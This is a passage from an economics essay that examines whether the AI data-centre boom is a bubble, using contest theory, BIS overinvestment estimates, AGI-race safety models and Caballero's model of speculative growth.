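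How long the chips last also matters less than how much they earn each year. If the $600 billion of chips in the illustration last the full five years, but competition from newer chips cuts their rent by 30 percent a year, they would have to bring in about $268 billion in the first year. Chips that last only three years but earn the same amount each year would need $241 billion a year. So even if the companies are right about how long chips run, they could be wrong about how soon the chips must earn back their cost.

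Rental prices are better evidence of how long chips stay useful than accounting rules are. According to 智通财经's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026), Goldman found in September 2026 that the price of computing power was well above the bank's long-run assumption, and that investors were seeing good returns on equipment bought from 2023 to 2025. Both findings count against the view that chips are nearly worthless after two years. But they cover the whole market, and in a shortage customers who can't get new chips will pay well for old ones. Rents for three-year-old chips will be a better test once the data centres now under construction have opened.

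### Whether customers will pay enough

Some critics think the revenue will never come. Storm (2025), an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that the strategy of improving AI by adding ever more data and chips "must fail". He expects costs to rise faster than revenue and companies to borrow heavily against chips that soon become obsolete. He also expects shortages of workers, equipment and grid connections to delay construction, and thinks large language models will never be reliable enough for important work.

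The technical part of this argument has aged badly. Storm says that language models only match patterns, and cites an experiment by Apple researchers in which leading models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, even when given the solution method. But a ten-disc puzzle takes at least 1,023 moves, and failing to write them all out is weak evidence of whether a model can do paid work. A model can instead write a short program that prints the moves. Storm accepts that AI is good at writing code, but treats this as a specialised use that doesn't need huge data centres. But companies now pay for general-purpose models to write their code, and dcahn considers this the clearest way yet for data centres to earn back their cost.

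*AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) gives an example from outside programming. Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes that ten people with today's AI could do most of what its staff of about 35 did then. This is one economist's judgment, and many former colleagues disagreed, but it is hard to reconcile with Storm's prediction that such models will never work properly. Somebody still has to check the output for errors, but businesses keep buying.

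Storm's economic points are stronger, though they partly conflict. If shortages prevent companies from building data centres, computing power will stay scarce and expensive, which makes the glut he also predicts less likely. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 shows that costs need not always outrun revenue. The warning about debt looks stronger. Baker (2026), in *The Big Problem With AI*, reports that the yield on CoreWeave's long-term debt has passed 16 percent and that Oracle's is approaching 9 percent. If the $1 trillion in the illustration had to earn 16 percent instead of 10, the required revenue would rise from $411 billion a year to about $501 billion.

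Demand is also narrower than the developers' sales suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity is small so far. Goldman's figures from June 2026, as reported by 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*, show that 12.6 percent of people used AI every day, only two percentage points more than a year before. About 54 percent of companies discussed AI and productivity on their earnings calls, but only 2 percent quantified its effect on profits.

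Sales have risen very fast while most firms have hardly started using AI, which could mean there is room to grow. But new users may pay less than the first ones did. Baker notes that much of the growth is in free or cheap AI, and Bernstein and Cummings point out that some large companies, including AT&T, are switching more of their work to open-source models. Developers have also been cutting prices. If the price of a given amount of AI work halves, customers must buy more than twice as much for revenue to grow.

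### The reply that early gaps are normal

Defenders of the spending reply that new infrastructure usually costs more than it earns at first, and Bernstein and Cummings agree. In 1900, electricity supplied 5 percent of mechanical power, and it took another 30 years to reach 80 percent, partly because factories had to be rearranged to use it well. AI developers' early losses also have precedents, but those were smaller. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and OpenAI $1.60, more than five times Amazon's rate in 1999. Such a ratio can improve fast, since Anthropic quickly moved to an operating profit in 2026.

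In some forecasts, AI revenue takes years to catch up with spending. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) projected nearly $4 trillion of capital spending by 2030 against just under $2 trillion of AI revenue, with yearly revenue catching up in about 2032. But the six companies alone now plan to spend well over $4 trillion by 2030, so the wait could be longer. Goldman economists argued in October 2025 that AI investment was small by historical standards, at less than 1 percent of American GDP compared with 2 to 5 percent in earlier technology booms (Fortune, 2025). That comparison is also out of date, because the hyperscalers' spending alone is now about 2.4 percent of GDP.

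The more persuasive reply is that the companies may not have to wait long. LPL Financial (2026) estimates that an average hyperscaler's cloud business will earn a return in the mid-teens if its revenue grows by more than 30 percent a year from 2025 to 2030. Revenue would have to almost quadruple in those five years, but cloud revenue is currently growing by more than 45 percent a year.

If growth does slow, the companies can take little reassurance from the history of electricity and railways, because delay costs much more when equipment is short-lived. Suppose the assets in the illustration earn nothing for their first two years. To make up the loss before they wear out, the buildings would then need to bring in 26 percent more each year than if they had earned from the start, and the chips 84 percent more. Ryan Cummings told Peck that AI will probably bring trillions of dollars in profits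 eventually, but not soon enough to justify these investments.

### What price tests can show

Poor investments alone don't make shares overpriced, so some economists look for bubbles in share prices. The overpriced part of a share's price pays no income, so a risk-neutral investor will hold it only if it grows at the rate of return they require. At 10 percent a year, a $10 bubble has to grow to $11 after one year and about $26 after ten. If the company's earnings grow more slowly than the bubble, the share price keeps rising relative to earnings.

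The usual test fits past prices to an equation such as

*p*ₜ = *a* + *ρp*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is today's price, often measured relative to earnings or dividends, *p*ₜ₋₁ is the previous one, *a* is a constant and *e*ₜ is a random change. If *ρ* is 1, the price wanders without any tendency to speed up. If *ρ* is greater than 1, increases feed on themselves and the price is explosive. Economists repeat the test over many overlapping periods, because a bubble that grows and bursts can be invisible in a long run of data.

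Wang and Chen (2026) explain in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that such tests can identify explosive prices but can't prove that investors are irrational. A company's prospects can also improve explosively. For example, Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Comparing prices with estimated fundamental value doesn't solve this, because a large gap may mean that the estimate is wrong. Another method is to look for prices that rise faster than exponentially with increasingly rapid swings, but the results depend on careful calibration. Wang and Chen also cite research by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower average returns.

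Wang and Chen conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the most risk in private AI developers with very high valuations, applications that make little profit, and speculative data centre projects. They consider the largest listed infrastructure companies better supported, because these already have high revenue and profit margins. They base their conclusion on published evidence on revenue, spending and valuations. They also outline a test for explosive growth in AI share prices, but only as an illustrative design, without new results.

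## The case that competition makes firms invest too much

Firms can invest too much even if every share is fairly priced and nobody is buying assets they think are overpriced in the hope of selling them for more to a "greater fool". This happens when part of what a firm gains by investing is income taken from its rivals, as with the two data centres in the invented town. Several economists think the race to build frontier AI works similarly.

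### The arithmetic of a contest

A contest is a competition in which every participant pays its costs and only some win the prize. In the standard version, which the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If the prize is *V*, the firm spends *x* and its rivals spend *S* in total, the firm's expected profit is

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*.

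The firm should keep spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

*V* × *S*/(*x* + *S*)² = 1.

With *n* equal firms, everyone spends the same amount, so *S* = (*n* − 1)*x* and *x* + *S* = *nx*. Substituting these gives

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

Together the *n* firms spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*, where *V* is the value of the prize. That is half the prize if there are two firms and 80 percent if there are five. For a prize of $1 trillion, each of five firms spends $160 billion for a one-in-five chance of winning, and expects a profit of $40 billion.

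All five firms would do better if they all spent less. If each spent $80 billion, each would have the same chance of winning as before and an expected profit of $120 billion. But any one of them could raise its spending to about $246 billion, which would lift its chance of winning to 43 percent and its expected profit to $189 billion. The others would have to respond, and spending would climb back to $160 billion each.

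Firms can overinvest in this way without a bubble. Once the five firms have spent their money, each has a one in five chance of being worth $1 trillion, so a fair price for each company is $200 billion, ignoring any extra return investors want for taking risk. When the contest ends, one company is worth $1 trillion and the other four are worth nothing. Shareholders who bought at $200 billion didn't pay too much, even though the outcome would look like a burst bubble to most people.

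The amount of waste depends on how reliably money buys victory. In Tullock's contest the biggest spender can lose. In an all-pay auction the biggest spender always wins, and the losers still pay. Two equal firms can't settle on fixed amounts in such an auction, because either could win by spending slightly more than the other. Each has to be unpredictable instead. If one firm's spending is equally likely to be anything between zero and *V*, a rival that spends *x* wins with probability *x*/*V*, and its expected profit is

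*V* × *x*/*V* − *x* = 0,

whatever amount it chooses. Each firm then spends *V*/2 on average, so together they spend the whole prize. The economists Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries showed in 1996 that expected spending also equals the whole prize when there are more than two equal firms. This is only an average, and half the time two firms spend more than the prize is worth. The AI race probably lies between the two versions, since a bigger computing budget helps a developer but doesn't guarantee it the best model.

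Both versions assume the firms are equal. If the prize is worth $1 trillion to one firm and $500 billion to the other, expected spending in the all-pay auction falls to $375 billion, because the weaker firm stays out half the time and the stronger one never needs to spend more than $500 billion. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) uses an all-pay contest to study the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. It concludes that only the most competitive teams would take part. So if one company pulled far ahead, the others might give up and total spending could fall.

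### Why a known end date does not stop a race

A fixed end date is a problem for a bubble because somebody must be left holding the overpriced asset when trading stops. A contest avoids this problem because the winner collects the prize from its customers, so nobody has to resell anything.

Suppose all five firms know that their contest will end in exactly four years. Spending on the last day is worthwhile because it raises a firm's chance of winning the prize, and earlier spending is worthwhile for the same reason. Backward induction (reasoning from the last date to the present) therefore gives the firms no reason to stop. The delay only makes the prize worth less today. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $1 trillion in four years is worth $683 billion now, so the firms would spend $546 billion in today's money instead of $800 billion.

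This explains the firms' spending, but it doesn't justify every share price. A trader who pays $300 billion for one of the five companies when its fair price is $200 billion still needs to find another buyer before the result is known.

A race can also end without a fixed date. Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's central bank, said the AI race may slow or wind down if someone wins it, or if investors lose confidence and charge more for financing, according to TechNode Global.

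### Why firms do not slow down alone

The large cloud companies are defending existing businesses as well as pursuing a new one. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* describes the cloud industry as a ruthless oligopoly, worth about $250 billion, whose leaders can't risk waiting to see how AI develops.

A business to defend makes the contest more expensive. Suppose each of the five firms would lose an existing business worth $200 billion if a rival won the $1 trillion prize. The difference between winning and losing is then $1.2 trillion, so each firm spends $192 billion. Its expected profit is

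0.2 × $1,000 billion − 0.8 × $200 billion − $192 billion = −$152 billion.

Racing is still the better choice for each firm, because a firm that stayed out would certainly lose its $200 billion business, even though all five would be richer if the prize had never existed.

Executives have described their decisions in similar terms. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He added that any surplus infrastructure would be useful for a long time and that the company could put it to other uses. This applies better to buildings than to chips. In September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but being late to superintelligence was the bigger risk.

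Developers also cite competition as a reason not to slow down for safety. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that stopping wouldn't help anyone if rival labs carried on.

These statements fit the contest model, but executives who had simply misjudged demand might say the same things. They also don't show that a firm should spend heavily whatever its rivals do. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, makes that stronger claim, calling heavy investment the dominant choice because falling behind threatens a firm's existence, while overinvesting only costs money. In Tullock's contest, a firm's best response to its rivals' spending is

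*x* = √(*V* × *S*) − *S*.

If the other four firms raised their combined spending from $640 billion to $810 billion, the fifth firm should cut its own from $160 billion to $90 billion. If they spent $1 trillion, it should spend nothing. Overinvesting with borrowed money can also threaten a firm's survival.

It isn't clear that shareholders would punish a firm for cutting back. Meta's shares lost about a quarter of their value in one day in October 2022, after the company forecast higher spending. In February 2023 it lowered its forecast of that year's capital spending by $4 billion and announced another $40 billion of share buybacks, and the shares rose 23 percent in a day. The buybacks and better-than-expected revenue explain some of that rise. ChatGPT was only two months old at the time, so investors may not have seen the cut as Meta giving up its place in an AI race.

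More recent cases are less informative. Microsoft's cut in October 2026 was due to late deliveries, not a decision to slow down. Alphabet's shares fell 10 percent that month when it reported record capital spending, but its net profit had also fallen by a quarter.

### The BIS estimates of overinvestment

The most direct estimate of how much competition inflates AI spending comes from *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The paper models a contest in which a few firms will take most of the market. Each firm considers what it could win but ignores the losses its spending causes its rivals, so together they invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify.

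In the model, firms can also commit money early to gain a head start, including by borrowing and by taking stakes in one another. This rush makes a bust more likely. Firms commit the money before they know how productive AI will be, and if AI disappoints, the money is hard to recover, particularly since AI chips have few other uses. Larger booms in the model end in deeper busts, and only a strong improvement in AI's productivity can sustain the boom.

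Rungcharoenkitkul chose the model's parameters to match company accounts and published deals. In the baseline, which the paper calls conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. That rises to about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that customers don't buy much more computing power when its price falls.

How much a firm's investment hurts its rivals depends on the elasticity of demand. Suppose five firms each own one data centre, and $100 billion of yearly revenue is split equally among the data centres. One firm builds a second, which costs $12 billion a year. If customers buy enough more to raise total revenue to $120 billion, the builder's revenue goes from $20 billion to $40 billion and its rivals lose nothing. If total revenue stays at $100 billion, the builder owns two of the six data centres and gets $33.3 billion. It still gains $1.3 billion after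 costs, but its rivals together lose $13.3 billion, leaving the industry $12 billion worse off.

Hyperscalers are forecast to spend roughly $600 billion more in 2026 than they did before the boom. If that increase were 1.5 times the efficient amount, about $200 billion of it would be excess. If it were three times, about $400 billion would be. These figures only indicate the scale, because the model's estimate covers the whole boom, not a single year.

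The BIS estimates also weaken the argument that high spending reveals high productivity. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of a 2.7-fold jump assumes that firms are investing the right amount. If the right amount were two thirds of what they are spending, the same formula would give a jump of about 1.9-fold, or about 1.2-fold if it were one third.

But calibration shows only how much AI companies would overinvest if they were in such a contest, not whether they are in one. According to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, Rungcharoenkitkul writes that demand for AI services is clearly vast and could justify a large expansion, and that the warning applies only if contest motives are shaping investment this time.

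The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same model to compare two outcomes if AI spending totals $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In the first, AI earns all the revenue firms expect. In the second, AI is half as productive and some of the financing collapses. The industry's surplus (revenue minus capital spending and debt payments) shrinks as competition pushes up spending, and could become negative in the second outcome. Planned spending already exceeds this range. Bernstein and Cummings estimate it at $5.7 trillion for 2026 to 2030.

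The BIS also argues that shortages can make overinvestment worse, because firms sign long contracts to secure future capacity and are stuck with them if demand falls short. A shortage of computing power today is weaker evidence against overinvestment than it seems, because some of the demand may come from firms that fear being left without capacity later.

The surplus in the annual report leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay, and counting that gain can reverse the conclusion. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models rivals that decide how often to release new AI models. They release more often than a cartel maximizing joint profit would, because each release takes customers from the other firm. But they release less often than would be best for society, because developers can't capture all the benefits to customers, and this shortfall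 is larger than the excess over the cartel's rate. The result concerns releases, not data centres, but it shows that a race can be wasteful for shareholders while still giving customers less than the ideal amount.

### Racing for AGI at a negative expected value

Firms may even race towards something they expect to make them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which delays arrival but lowers the risk of a catastrophe that the paper calls "doom".

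When more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that gets there only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but the firms still race.

They do so because a catastrophe would harm them whoever caused it. Suppose AGI is worth $1 trillion to the first of two firms to build it, but has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each firm the equivalent of $5 trillion. The expected value of getting there first is

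0.8 × $1 trillion − 0.2 × $5 trillion = −$200 billion.

If the other firm is going to build AGI anyway, staying out is worth −$1 trillion, because the firm faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. Joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth −$600 billion before costs. The firm should therefore join if joining costs less than $400 billion.

If neither firm raced, both would have zero, and neither would want to start. So in this simplified example, a firm that knew its rival would stay out would stay out too. Similarly, in the fuller model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach leads its rivals to slow down. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, adds that this could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions of dollars. Common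 rules would let them slow down without falling behind.

In the model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and competition moves more of it from safety to speed. The model can therefore show that firms spend money badly, but not that they build too many data centres. The expected value is also negative only if the firms care enough about a catastrophe. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so managers would probably have to count harm to themselves and other people as well as financial losses.

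Other models lead to different conclusions about whether danger stops a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh on two firms that share the risk of a disaster. In their model, the race can go on forever if the risk is low, but a high risk rules it out. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when neither can see how far the other has got.

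Standard investment theory says that a firm facing great uncertainty should often wait, because it can learn more before committing money that it can't get back. Tan's *The Suicide Region* argues that fear of a rival moving first can override this reason to wait, but the players in its model are countries. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead some firms to deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, and others to hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

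### Whether the winners will last

How much firms should spend on a contest depends on what the winner gets and for how long. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) called the race to build the best AI a winner-take-all game with strong network effects (a product becomes more valuable as more people use it). The evidence for this is mixed and differs between developers and cloud companies.

Scale favours a small number of winners, because few companies can afford to build a training campus. Lock-in, the difficulty of switching supplier, protects cloud companies because their customers sign long contracts. It protects developers much less. Many of Anthropic's customers, for example, pay by usage and could leave without breaking a contract.

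A lead could also reinforce itself. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, use the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting dominance. For example, a developer might use its best model to speed up its research and move further ahead. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which is mainly about the United States and China, argues that a leader might not need the best model if it deploys AI more widely or builds more infrastructure. If so, data centres could secure a lasting lead even if rivals' models are just as good. The essay offers a framework for recognising such an advantage, but doesn't show that any company has one.

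Leads in model quality have been short-lived so far. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October 2026, but by 18 November models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. AI World cites research showing that, on some benchmarks, their gap with closed models shrank from 8 percent to 1.7 percent in a year.

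Prices have also fallen quickly. According to the same research, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Better chips and software also made models cheaper to run, so the drop doesn't prove that competition has destroyed profits. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts in the third quarter of 2026 reduced its revenue by only about 3 percent, but it could have to make larger cuts later because its customers are free to leave.

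The table shows how much firms should spend in Tullock's contest under different assumptions about the prize, which is worth $1 trillion unless stated otherwise. The row with two winners uses an extension of the contest by the economists Derek Clark and Christian Riis. *The AI investment race* cites their work.

| Contest | Each firm spends | Total spending | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
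| Two firms, one winner | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| Five firms, one winner | $160 billion | $800 billion | $40 billion |
| Five firms, two winners with $500 billion each | $135 billion | $675 billion | $65 billion |
| Five firms, one winner, prize of only $500 billion | $80 billion | $400 billion | $20 billion |
| Five firms, $600 billion split equally whatever they spend, $400 billion to one winner | $64 billion | $320 billion | $136 billion |

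A smaller prize reduces spending in proportion only if firms expect it to be smaller. If five firms each spend $160 billion competing for a prize they expect to be worth $1 trillion, and price competition then cuts it to $500 billion, they lose a combined $300 billion.

Sharing the prize reduces overinvestment only if a firm's share doesn't depend on its spending. If five companies divide the market in proportion to the computing power they have bought, each is certain to get *x*/(*x* + *S*) of the revenue, where *x* is its own computing power and *S* is its rivals' total. In a winner-take-all market, that fraction would be its chance of getting all the revenue. The expected profit is the same, so a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average payoff, spends just as much. Firms can therefore overinvest even when no firm wins the whole market.

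Frequent changes of leader don't necessarily prevent overinvestment either. Suppose the leader earns $100 billion at the end of each year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a permanent lead is worth $1 trillion, and five firms would together spend $800 billion competing for it. If they instead had to compete for the lead every year, they would together spend about $73 billion at the start of each year, which also has a present value of $800 billion. In the release race in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the lead changes two to twelve times a year, depending on the cost of a release, and the firms still release more often than a cartel would.

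Short leads do make it harder to justify spending so much in advance. A data centre takes years to build and pay off, so it is a poor way to win a lead that lasts a few months, unless its owner can use it to compete for the next lead or rent it to whoever is ahead.

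## The case that an overvaluation can leave lasting gains

What companies build with money from overpriced shares may stay useful after prices fall. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero develops this idea in a model of the whole economy. He argues that a temporary overvaluation of AI companies could leave the economy permanently richer if firms install enough capital before prices correct. He has revised the paper several times, and the June 2026 version differs in an important way from the one he published in January.

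### Three places where the economy can settle

The model has two kinds of capital. Conventional capital, such as factories and ordinary machines, needs labour to work with it. AI capital does work that people would otherwise do, so it adds to the supply of labour. If *K*₁ is conventional capital and *K*₂ is AI capital, output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*₁^α × *N*^(1−α), where *N* = 1 + γ*K*₂.

Here *N* is total labour, the 1 is the human workforce, and γ is the labour that each unit of AI capital supplies. *A* is productivity, and α is one third in Caballero's example.

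Normally the return on capital falls as an economy accumulates more of it, because each new machine has fewer workers to run it. In this model, the return stops falling once AI is profitable to use. Firms then divide new capital between machines and AI so that the ratio of machines to labour stays the same, and each new unit of capital earns as much as the last. The return starts falling again when AI reaches a limit set by data, computing power or the ability of organisations to use it.

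Workers in the model spend all their wages, while capital owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. The richer they are, the larger the share of their income they save and the lower the return they will accept. When the economy is at rest, owners with total wealth *W* require a return of

*R* = ρ/(1 + θ*W*),

where ρ is the return they would require with no wealth and θ measures how much they value being rich. AI moves income from workers to owners, which increases saving and makes it cheaper to finance a large stock of capital.

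Investment depends on *q*, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. Capital grows at an annual rate of ψ × ln *q* − δ, where δ is depreciation and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices. In Caballero's example, δ is 5 percent and ψ is 0.4, so capital stays constant when *q* is about 1.13 and grows by 2.3 percent a year when *q* is 1.20.

A steady state is a level of capital that the economy has no tendency to leave. The price must be at the level *q̄* that keeps capital constant, and each unit of capital must pay just enough to cover depreciation and the return that owners require:

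payout = *q̄* × [δ + ρ/(1 + θ*q̄K*)],

where *K* is all capital together. The table shows the three solutions with the parameters that Caballero uses to draw his figures. He describes the figures as illustrative and did not calibrate them to the actual economy, so the sizes are not forecasts.

| | Low state | Middle state | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (model units) | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.51 |
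| Yearly payout per dollar of capital, at replacement cost | 9.1 cents | 8.9 cents | 8.6 cents |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Output (low state = 100) | 100 | 104 | 110 |
| Wage (low state = 100) | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Workers' share of output | 67% | 65% | 62% |

The low state has no AI, and in the high state AI is at its limit. The middle state lies on the flat stretch and is unstable. If capital rises slightly above that level, the payout stays the same, but owners are richer and accept a lower return, so they add more capital. If it falls slightly below, owners require a higher return and capital shrinks further. If owners did not value wealth for its own sake, they would require the same return at every level of capital, and the economy would normally have only one steady state.

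### Why accurate forecasts keep the economy poor

Caballero finds that if investors in the low state forecast returns correctly, they can't fund the move to the high state by bidding up the price of capital in anticipation of it.

An investor who buys at the low state's normal price of 1.13 earns 3.0 percent a year after depreciation. At a price of 1.20, the same payout yields only 2.6 percent, so the price would have to keep rising to make up the difference. But a higher price draws more of the economy's income into investment, and if the price kept rising, capital owners would eventually have nothing left to consume. Rational investors know the price can't keep rising, so they never pay 1.20.

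A rational path to the high state exists, but only once the economy has more capital than in the middle state. Caballero checks this by computing the paths for the example but does not prove it for every version of the model.

### A race between building and learning

An overvaluation can carry the economy across the gap. Suppose investors come to believe, wrongly, that capital earns an extra return of *x* a year. They bid up its price, and firms build more. As the extra return fails to appear, investors revise their belief downwards:

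*x*ₜ = *x*₀/(1 + *h*₀*t*),

where *x*₀ is the initial belief, *t* is the number of years and *h*₀ is the initial speed of learning. If investors start out expecting an extra 2 percentage points and *h*₀ is 0.25, they still expect 1 point after four years and half a point after twelve.

The boom succeeds if capital passes the middle state before the belief becomes too weak to support the high price. In a revision dated July 2026, Caballero gives a formula for the weakest belief that can support that price. With the parameters in the table, this minimum is about 0.3 percentage points until firms begin to use AI, then falls steadily to zero at the middle state. A belief barely above the minimum still fails because it hardly raises the price, so capital grows too slowly. A boom can therefore succeed with modest optimism that lasts, even when strong optimism that fades quickly would fail.

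Even with the strongest optimism, the overvaluation in the example must last more than four years to move capital from the low state to the middle one. Capital has to grow by 11 percent, and it can't grow faster than about 2.5 percent a year, because at that rate investment uses up everything that capital owners receive.

Prices fall whether the boom succeeds or fails, because *q* is the same in every steady state. They fall gradually after a success, while capital keeps growing, but drop suddenly after a failure, and firms then let capital wear out until the economy returns to the low state. A crash in AI shares would therefore not show that the technology was useless or that all the investment had been wasted.

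This overvaluation is not quite a bubble in the narrow sense. Buyers pay more than capital will earn because they overestimate its earnings, not because they plan to resell it. All capital owners in the model hold the same belief, so there is no more optimistic buyer to sell to.

### Who gains and who pays

In the model, workers' share of output falls, but their wages never drop below the starting level, even if the boom fails. AI competes with workers, but firms also install enough conventional machinery to offset the effect on wages.

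Capital owners fund the boom by consuming less. In the low state of the example, they receive 9.1 cents a year on each dollar of capital, spend 5.7 cents replacing what wears out and consume the other 3.4 cents. If optimism pushes *q* up to 1.20, they invest 8.8 cents and have less than half a cent left to consume. They accept this because they expect high returns, which they never receive. If the boom succeeds, they end up richer, but with extreme optimism they give up so much consumption early on that they would have been better off staying in the low state.

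The reassuring result for workers depends on the simplifying assumptions that everyone has a job and that workers own no shares. Neither was true in the dot-com bust. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, reports that 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs and that seven in ten 401(k) retirement accounts lost at least a fifth of their value.

### What changed between January and June

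In January 2026 Caballero concluded instead that high valuations were not a sign of irrational exuberance. If enough investors became optimistic together, prices would jump, firms would build, and the resulting growth would justify the prices. He called this path "rational but fragile", because a loss of confidence could cause a crash that justified itself in the same way. He kept the phrase in a draft of 13 May, but by 11 June he had removed the rational path from the low state to the high one.

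The likely reason is a change in how the model treats capital owners' spending. The January version used a simplified rule that was exact at only one level of wealth. The June version calculates spending from owners' preferences and the output left after investment.

The change brings the model much closer to the view that AI shares are overpriced. Under the January model, one could defend high prices as forecasts that would come true if enough people believed them. In the June model, investors who forecast correctly would never start the boom, so the prices that set it off are too high even if everything goes well. The remaining defence is that the outcome can be good, mostly for people other than the investors.

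The July revision softens this a little by suggesting that investors may start with a reasonable but optimistic guess about a new technology and turn out to be wrong, much as in Pastor and Veronesi's account of the internet boom. But the investors still price capital as if their latest estimate would never change. The abstract Caballero had posted by November 2026 also continues to rely on "temporary overvaluation".

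None of the versions shows that the AI boom works this way. Caballero described the January paper as a possibility argument, and the later versions don't estimate how much capital would be enough. The model is also hard to refute, because it is consistent with high prices now and with a crash later. It implies that interest rates rise during the boom and end up lower once the high state arrives. The July revision cites research finding that long-term government bond yields fall around major AI model releases, and interprets the fall as news about the eventual high state. But a rise in yields could also have counted as support for the model, as a sign of the boom.

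### What would be left after a bust

The idea that a financial mania can leave something useful behind long predates AI. The July revision opens with John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1931 that the investment of 1925 to 1929 had "enormously enriched" the world, though some of it had been ill-judged.

The telecoms bust is the usual modern example. Investors lost heavily. Ramzanali notes that the Nasdaq index fell by about 80 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and took 15 years to regain its peak. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* reports that 47 of the local telephone companies formed to compete with the incumbents went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. But their optical fibre could last for decades and their switching equipment for 10 to 20 years, and new companies bought these assets cheaply and used them to compete. Railway companies likewise paid for bridges, tunnels and embankments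 that outlasted them.

AI chips don't last nearly as long, which is the main objection to applying this history to AI. According to the same draft, an overextended company's chips will be two or three generations old by the time it fails, and a newcomer who buys them won't be able to compete with rivals running new ones. This overstates the case, because old chips can still make money for a buyer who gets them cheaply enough. But even chips that last five years leave much less behind than fibre does. In the earlier illustration, $1 trillion is spent on five-year chips and twenty-year buildings. If both lose value evenly, then five years after construction stops, the chips are worthless and the buildings are worth $300 billion. The same sum spent on fibre with a twenty-year life would still be worth $750 billion.

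In Caballero's model, a gain can outlast the original machines because owners in the high state find it profitable to keep replacing them. Short-lived chips are still a problem, because more of each year's spending goes on replacement and AI capital has to earn more to be worth keeping. The July revision explicitly requires the payout on AI capital to exceed the cost of depreciation. The example meets this condition comfortably, with a payout of 8.9 cents and a depreciation cost of 5.7 cents. But the payout must also cover the return that owners require, which leaves very little room. If nothing else changed, the high state would disappear once depreciation rose from 5 percent a year to about 5.2 percent. Letting the economy use much more AI would raise that limit, but only to about 7.4 percent. These rates are more typical of buildings than of chips. The mix of chips and buildings described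 above depreciates at about 14 percent a year. At that rate, AI capital would have to earn nearly 20 cents just to cover depreciation, more than twice its whole payout in the example.

AI equipment may well earn that much if the returns Morgan Stanley estimates persist with a much bigger supply of computing power. Fast depreciation makes the high state harder to reach but doesn't rule it out.

The usual reply to the objection is that the boom also pays for buildings and power connections, which last much longer than chips, and that a new owner could put new chips in the buildings. The substations and grid connection make up only about 5 percent of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's training campus, but they could be worth much more than they cost where new connections are slow to get. Ramzanali suggests that after a crash, governments could buy stranded data centres, some with their own power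 generation, at steep discounts and run them as a public cloud for researchers.

Software and skills could also outlast the chips. A trained model doesn't wear out, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can go on using it if its developer fails. But models go out of date within months, so the methods for building them are probably worth more than the models. Much of the knowledge of those methods is held by people who would need jobs after a bust. Companies now pay for a large share of AI research, and Ramzanali expects them to cut it quickly in a crash, because research costs a lot and often brings no immediate profit.

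## The case that a known end date rules out bubbles

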